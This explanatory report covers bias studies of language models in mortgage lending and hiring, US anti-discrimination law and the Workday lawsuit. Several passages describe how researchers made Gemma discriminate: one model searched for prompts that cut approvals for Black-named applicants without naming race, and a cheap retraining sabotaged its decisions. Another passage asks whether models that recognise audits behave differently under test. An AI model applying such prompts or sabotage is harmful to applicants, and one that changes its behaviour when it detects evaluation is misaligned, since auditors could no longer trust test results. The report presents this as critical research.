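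Two models from 2024, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, also treated the names equally, so newer models being fairer can't alone explain the result. The results also depend on what the model is asked. Tripathy and Buckmann didn't ask for interest rates, where Bowen and colleagues found the most consistent gaps. When Cook and Kazinnik asked Llama 3.1 8B for a rate and stated the applicant's race, it gave different rates to Black and white applicants with the same profile in 22% of cases, with an average gap of 5 basis points.

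Tripathy and Buckmann also looked inside Gemma, which processes text in 48 layers, each producing a long list of numbers. At each layer, they averaged the lists for applications with Black names and for applications with white names, and measured the difference between the two averages. The difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies information about race and suppresses it just before answering.

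That may overstate the growth. The difference was about 1% of the size of the numbers both halfway through the model and near the end, so much of the increase may come from all the numbers getting larger.

To test whether this information could affect decisions, they took 32 approved applications with white names and added the difference, multiplied by up to 40, to the model's internal numbers. Adding the largest multiple in the middle layers turned nearly every approval into a rejection. Subtracting the difference for rejected applications with Black names produced few approvals. In Qwen2.5, the method worked best on applications with Black names, so the asymmetry depends on the model.

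Forty times 1% is a large disturbance, and it might push a model towards rejection for reasons that have little to do with race. Tripathy and Buckmann checked this with differences between names of the same race, which had much less effect. But those differences were also much smaller, so multiplying them by the same factors pushed the model less. A fairer check would scale both kinds of difference to the same size.

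Their experiment with prompts is more relevant to lenders. They had a second language model write instructions for Gemma and search for ones that lowered approvals for Black names but kept approvals for white names about the same. None of the four most effective instructions mentioned race. The top one told Gemma to look for "social credibility", and Gemma then approved 38% of applications with white names and 10% of those with Black names.

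That instruction and the second most effective one told Gemma to consider the applicant's name, which comes close to asking for discrimination. The other two didn't mention names and produced smaller gaps, 16% against 8% and 20% against 18%. These two instructions are more worrying in practice, because a lender could write something similar without meaning any harm. One of them favoured applicants whose careers and neighbourhoods resembled those of the institution's most stable past customers.

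Tripathy and Buckmann also made Gemma reject applicants with Black names by retraining fewer than 6,000 of its 12 billion parameters, for less than a dollar. This shows how cheaply somebody could sabotage a model, but it's weak evidence of hidden bias, because any model that can tell the names apart could learn to reject applicants with one set of names.

They want regulators to require tests of a model's internals as well as its decisions. But a loan officer can recognize that a name is more common among Black Americans and still decide fairly, so recognition alone isn't discrimination. The internal tests are most useful as a warning that equal results under one prompt may not hold under another.

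Gemma 3 is the newest model tested as an underwriter in these experiments. The results for GPT-4 Turbo and its contemporaries are more than two years old, and a lender can't use them to predict how a model released in 2026 would behave. Bowen and colleagues don't expect banks to use general-purpose models for underwriting without changes. They chose mortgages because mortgage lending is strictly regulated and its outcomes are easy to measure. Similar bias could affect customer service or financial advice.

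### What US law forbids

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction. According to the legal commentary site LexBlog, the prohibited grounds are race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the use of rights under consumer credit law. Lenders collect data on race so that regulators can check their decisions, but they may not use that data to make lending decisions. A lender whose model charged applicants more because they were listed as "Black" on the form would be engaging in disparate treatment.

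Whether the Act covers disparate impact is now in dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules under the Act, changed its Regulation B on 22 April 2026. The agency removed the "effects test" and stated that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, according to its official page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*. The change took effect on 21 July 2026 (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026).

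The agency argues that the Act's phrase "on the basis of" does not refer to the effects of an action (KPMG, 2026). *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that this is the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency has taken this position, and that most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed. In August, Berry (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims.

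The change matters most for practices that don't use race directly. Suppose a lender's model charges more in certain cities, even though the city doesn't help predict default. Under the old rule, the lender would have had to justify the practice. Under the CFPB's new reading, Black borrowers who pay more as a result have no claim under the Act unless they can show that the lender treated them differently because of race. Stricter standards that reduce defaults were easier to defend even under the old rule because, as Bhutta and colleagues note, a lender could call them a business necessity.

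The same rule restricts the special credit programmes that the Act allows for people whom ordinary lending serves badly. Lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for them.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organizations representing the plaintiffs. It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which Regulation B does not implement.

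## Language models asked to screen job applicants

In the mortgage experiments, most models gave Black applicants worse terms. The gaps are smaller when researchers ask language models to screen résumés, and in models released since 2024 they mostly favour Black applicants and women. Salary estimates still tend to be higher for men. These studies are paired audits, which measure how changing the name on an application affects a model's output, but not what share of each group the model would select from real applicants. A lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruiting software to thousands of employers, is about selection rates.

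### Fourteen models in place of recruiters

Economists first used paired audits to test human recruiters. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for white-sounding names, and repeats the experiment with 14 language models in place of the employers.

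The study used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, with four pairs of candidates for each, giving 24,024 pairs per model. Candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding one. Each model played an HR manager, read one profile at a time, and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. The table shows eight of the models, with gaps in percentage points and the group each gap favoured.

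| Model | Released | Candidates approved | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 2.12 (white) | 1.92 (men) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | not significant | 5.80 (women) |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 48% | 0.61 (Black) | 1.85 (women) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | 3.01 (Black) | 0.84 (women) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | 1.04 (Black) | 2.12 (women) |
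| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 78% | not significant | not significant |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | 0.67 (Black) | 0.18 (women) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 1.60 (Black) | 0.67 (women) |

Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names and four showed no significant gap. The gender test covered 12 of these models, with 48,048 pairs per model. Ten favoured women and two showed no significant gap.

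Gao and colleagues suggest that models first reproduced recruiters' bias, then reversed it, and have since moved towards neutrality. But the evidence for the first stage comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, and the evidence for the last comes from OpenAI's models. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the test, still favoured Black-sounding names by 1.60 points.

The comparison with human recruiters is also weak, because the gaps are similar in percentage points but very different in relative terms. GPT-3.5 Turbo approved about 92% of candidates with white-sounding names and 90% of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 2.1 points. In an older field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, employers called back about 9.7% and 6.5%, a gap of 3.2 points. Candidates with white-sounding names were therefore only about 2% more likely to be approved by GPT-3.5 Turbo, but 50% more likely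 to be called back by employers.

A model with no significant gap may still react to names. GPT-OSS 120B, which isn't in the table, gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, about 12%. It favoured the white-sounding name in 1,382 of them and the Black-sounding name in 1,421, so the differences almost cancelled out. Gemma 4 31B had a significant gap but gave different answers in only 2% of pairs. Gemma did much better by the standard of individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people. Some of these differences may be random, since a model can give different answers to the same request.

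### Better scores for women, higher pay for men

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether the preference for women extends to Japan, where women hold only about 11% of managerial posts. They converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female first names. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.16 points higher on average and also scored higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture. Only Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant preference.

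When the models were told to disregard the candidate's name and gender, the gap was 0.14 points instead of 0.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the mortgage experiment, a one-sentence instruction had removed GPT-4 Turbo's gap in approvals, so an instruction that works for lending may not work for hiring.

The male and female versions differed only in the name, so replacing it with a placeholder made them identical and removed nearly the whole gap. A real résumé can reveal gender in other ways, for example by listing a women's sports team. The placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the résumés that contained it.

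Questions about pay tend to produce the opposite result from questions about hiring. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports experiments from 2024 on seven models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but five of the seven recommended lower pay for women. Across all industries, the pay gap was less than 3 cents on the dollar.

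*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, used male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. All five models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. But the versions differed in wording as well as names and pronouns, with words such as "decisive" in the men's and "empathetic" in the women's. In a smaller test on four models, both versions used the same adjectives. The male name and pronouns still raised the estimate in three models when the models were told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they were told to act as a senior HR expert.

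GPT-4o mini estimated salaries $899 higher for the male versions, but it favoured women for phone interviews in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. An auditor who tested only salaries or only interviews would miss the bias in the other direction.

Results for GPT-3.5 also conflict. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which, on the JobFair benchmark, GPT-3.5 was biased against men in all three industries tested, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men. The early evidence therefore doesn't show a simple change from favouring men to favouring women.

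### Caste names and the order of a list

Field experiments have documented caste discrimination by private employers in India, but the evidence that language models discriminate by caste is mixed. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four open models résumés for 14 Indian jobs, some with surnames common among the castes and tribes that India's constitution protects and some with other surnames. They found no significant difference in scores. *Invisible Filters* (2025) likewise found no significant effect of caste or region when four models judged interview transcripts. But Roy and colleagues cite a study in which models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often.

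Individual scores could still differ sharply. For one IT job, GPT-OSS 120B scored the same résumé 55 out of 100 under the name "Pooja Nadar", whose surname is from a protected group, and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". Roy and colleagues picked out such examples after seeing the results, and some favored the protected group, so they are better evidence of erratic scoring than of caste bias. An applicant who lost 23 points because of a surname would have reason to complain whether the cause was bias or erratic scoring.

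The order of the résumés had a much clearer effect. When Roy and colleagues asked four models to choose the better of two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second. Two of them usually chose the second résumé even when it was the weaker one.

### Audits that models recognize

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. To see whether the same happens in hiring, lending and medical triage, Vohra and Ravikiran sent the models 40,726 requests to rate applications from 1 to 5, make yes-or-no decisions, or rank four applications at once.

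Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal. They had planned 36 comparisons, covering four demographic groups, three fields and three kinds of question. About two of the 36 would look significant by chance alone, and none was significant after they corrected for this. In hiring, Black-sounding names got ratings 0.05 points higher than white-sounding ones, which may be a small real advantage.

To check that their method could detect bias, they added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. The method measured the larger disparities quite accurately but could not reliably detect the smallest, which were about the size of the effects in dispute.

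The yes-or-no results for hiring look more precise, with a racial gap in shortlisting of 0.2 percentage points and a margin of error of about 0.4, but they come from only 12 applicant profiles and about 600 decisions per racial group. A margin that narrow suggests that almost every profile got the same answer whatever the name. Few of the profiles can have been borderline, and those are the cases where a name is most likely to change the decision. Names probably had more chance to affect the decision in the 6,000 advertisements used by Gao and colleagues.

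Vohra and Ravikiran also showed the models requests they had received earlier and asked what the requests were for. When a request had contained the same application under four names associated with different races, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time when answering in their own words and every time when answering a multiple-choice question. They had ranked the four applications equal every time.

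This doesn't prove that models hide a bias when they notice a test, because the models also gave equal ranks every time when the four copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they called those requests fairness tests just as often. Otherwise identical applications deserve equal ranks, so equal ranks in such an obvious audit don't show whether a model is fair or only cautious.

To disguise the audit, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed names associated with different races with applications of different quality. When the models described the request in their own words, they called it a fairness test only 2% of the time. With multiple choice, they chose that answer 70% of the time, but they also chose it 74% of the time for similar lists with no racial contrast, so the options seem to have suggested it. Models that had seen only one application never called the request a fairness test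 in their own words. Gao and colleagues also showed models one candidate at a time, which makes it less likely that their models behaved well because they recognized an audit.

List position mattered about as much as any demographic difference in the rankings. Being listed first gave an applicant an advantage of 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for the largest demographic difference. The study can't establish which effect is larger, so the paper's title overstates the result. Roy and colleagues found an advantage for the last applicant instead, so an employer would have to test its own system before correcting for order. Alternatively, it could score applicants separately, or repeat each comparison in every order and average the results.

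### Are the models copying recruiters?

Among the models that Gao and colleagues tested, only GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white-sounding names, as we would expect if language models simply copied recruiters in the United States. In the Japanese experiment, women scored higher than men for a finance manager's job, although we would expect a model that simply copied recruiters there to favour men for management jobs.

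Both teams suspect that the cause is the second stage of training, when developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Raters may reward answers that avoid any hint of prejudice, and the model may generalize this into a preference for groups that often face prejudice. It would then be imitating what people consider a good answer rather than how recruiters behave. Neither team tested this explanation, but somebody could test it on Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the largest racial gap, because Meta has released versions from before and after the second stage.

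The salary results are more consistent with models copying human bias. Gerszberg and colleagues note that American women working full time earn about 84 cents for every dollar men earn, and a model that learned about pay from ordinary text could reproduce part of that gap. This explanation is also a guess, because none of these studies traced the salary estimates to the training data.

Keita and colleagues report that when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details to the hiring prompt, simple instructions against bias stopped working. The models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, far more than the racial gaps Gao and colleagues found using prompts without such details.

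An employer therefore can't use the history of discrimination to predict which group a particular model will disadvantage. A preference for Black or female applicants is no legal defence, since US law forbids disparate treatment of white and male applicants too.

### When a paired audit and the four-fifths rule disagree

Even a model that ignores names can select groups at very different rates. Suppose 100 people from Group A and 100 from Group B apply for a job. The model advances everyone with at least three years of unbroken work experience, which is 60 people from Group A and 40 from Group B. Changing the name on an application never changes the decision, so the model passes every paired audit. But Group B's selection rate is 67% of Group A's, below the four-fifths threshold.

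The employer could ask everyone for two years instead of three, or lower the requirement only for Group B. In this example, 70 people in Group A and 58 in Group B have two years.

| | Three years for everyone | Two years for everyone | Three for Group A, two for Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A advanced | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Group B advanced | 40 | 58 | 58 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 67% | 83% | 97% |
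| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Paired audit | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The tests give different results because a paired audit holds experience constant, while differences in experience make the selection rates unequal. The four-fifths rule, a loose form of demographic parity, compares those rates regardless of why they differ. Roughly, a paired audit tests for disparate treatment and the four-fifths rule for disparate impact. The last column resembles the race-adjusted test scores that Congress banned in 1991. The middle column avoids that problem, but the employer has to accept less experienced candidates from both groups.

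The four-fifths rule can also miss discrimination. GPT-3.5 Turbo passes easily because it approved candidates with Black-sounding names 98% as often as those with white-sounding names. Yet it rejected them about a quarter more often, though the candidates differed only in name. The rule compares selection rates, so a tool that approves almost everybody can pass even if it rejects one group much more often than another. With few applicants, the rule can be too strict. If an employer interviews five out of ten people from one group and three out of ten from another, the ratio is 60%, but chance often produces a difference of that size.

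### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and received only rejections. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that some rejections came within hours, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that no person had read the applications.

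Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) summarizes Mobley's allegation that one Workday tool detects when an employer disfavours a protected group and then recommends fewer people from it. Mobley also alleges that the algorithms learn only from a company's existing employees. Workday disputes this and says that the tool merely connects employers to other companies' software. Another tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

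Workday argued that employers make the decisions, not its software. In 2024 Lin ruled that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer delegates part of its hiring to that company. She found it plausible that the software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims go ahead. According to her 2025 order, the plaintiffs in the age claim must show a significant disparate impact on a protected group, identify the specific practice at issue, and show a causal link between the two.

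The ruling of 22 June 2026 dealt with amendments to the complaint. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain, Lin decided four points:

- Claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act can proceed even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in California. Workday can be directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.
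- One plaintiff can pursue a disability claim that the software picks up indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave.
- Another plaintiff can't add a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, because the court had not given permission for it.
- For the same reason, the plaintiffs can't add a claim that Workday is liable as an employer for using the tools in its own hiring.

At this stage of the case, a judge considers only whether the allegations, if true, would break the law, so Lin did not decide whether the software discriminates. Workday told HR Dive that the claims were false and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". That answers an accusation of disparate treatment, but a model can ignore protected traits and still select groups at unequal rates, as the one in the example above did.

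Name-swapping audits would not resolve the case either. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs say could indicate his race. An auditor who changed only the name would leave Morehouse in both versions, so they could not detect a penalty for having attended it or for a gap in employment caused by illness.

The plaintiffs need selection rates, which are hard to get. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes two filings from 10 November 2026, in which Workday says that the data it handed over don't include applicants' ages and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that a magistrate judge had ruled in May that Workday could keep its bias-testing data confidential because its lawyers had curated them.

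In its November filings, Workday opposes the plaintiffs' request for a class action and asks Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of them. It also says plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been unsuccessful everywhere. Comparing the success rates of all older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer would be more informative. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

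### Federal and state rules

Applicants can still sue employers and their agents for disparate impact under federal law. The main statutes are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race and sex, and separate acts on age and disability. In March 2026, as HR Dive reported, Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age law does not protect job applicants. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, but a higher court may still disagree with her later.

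Government enforcement has changed more than the statutes. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, President Trump signed an order in April 2025 directing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The Commission had earlier supported Mobley, citing its own guidance on AI and selection procedures, but it later deleted that guidance. Private lawsuits can continue because an executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, but applicants now have to gather the evidence and pay for the lawsuits themselves.

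Some states and cities have added their own rules. The June ruling shows that California's law applies directly to Workday. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation.
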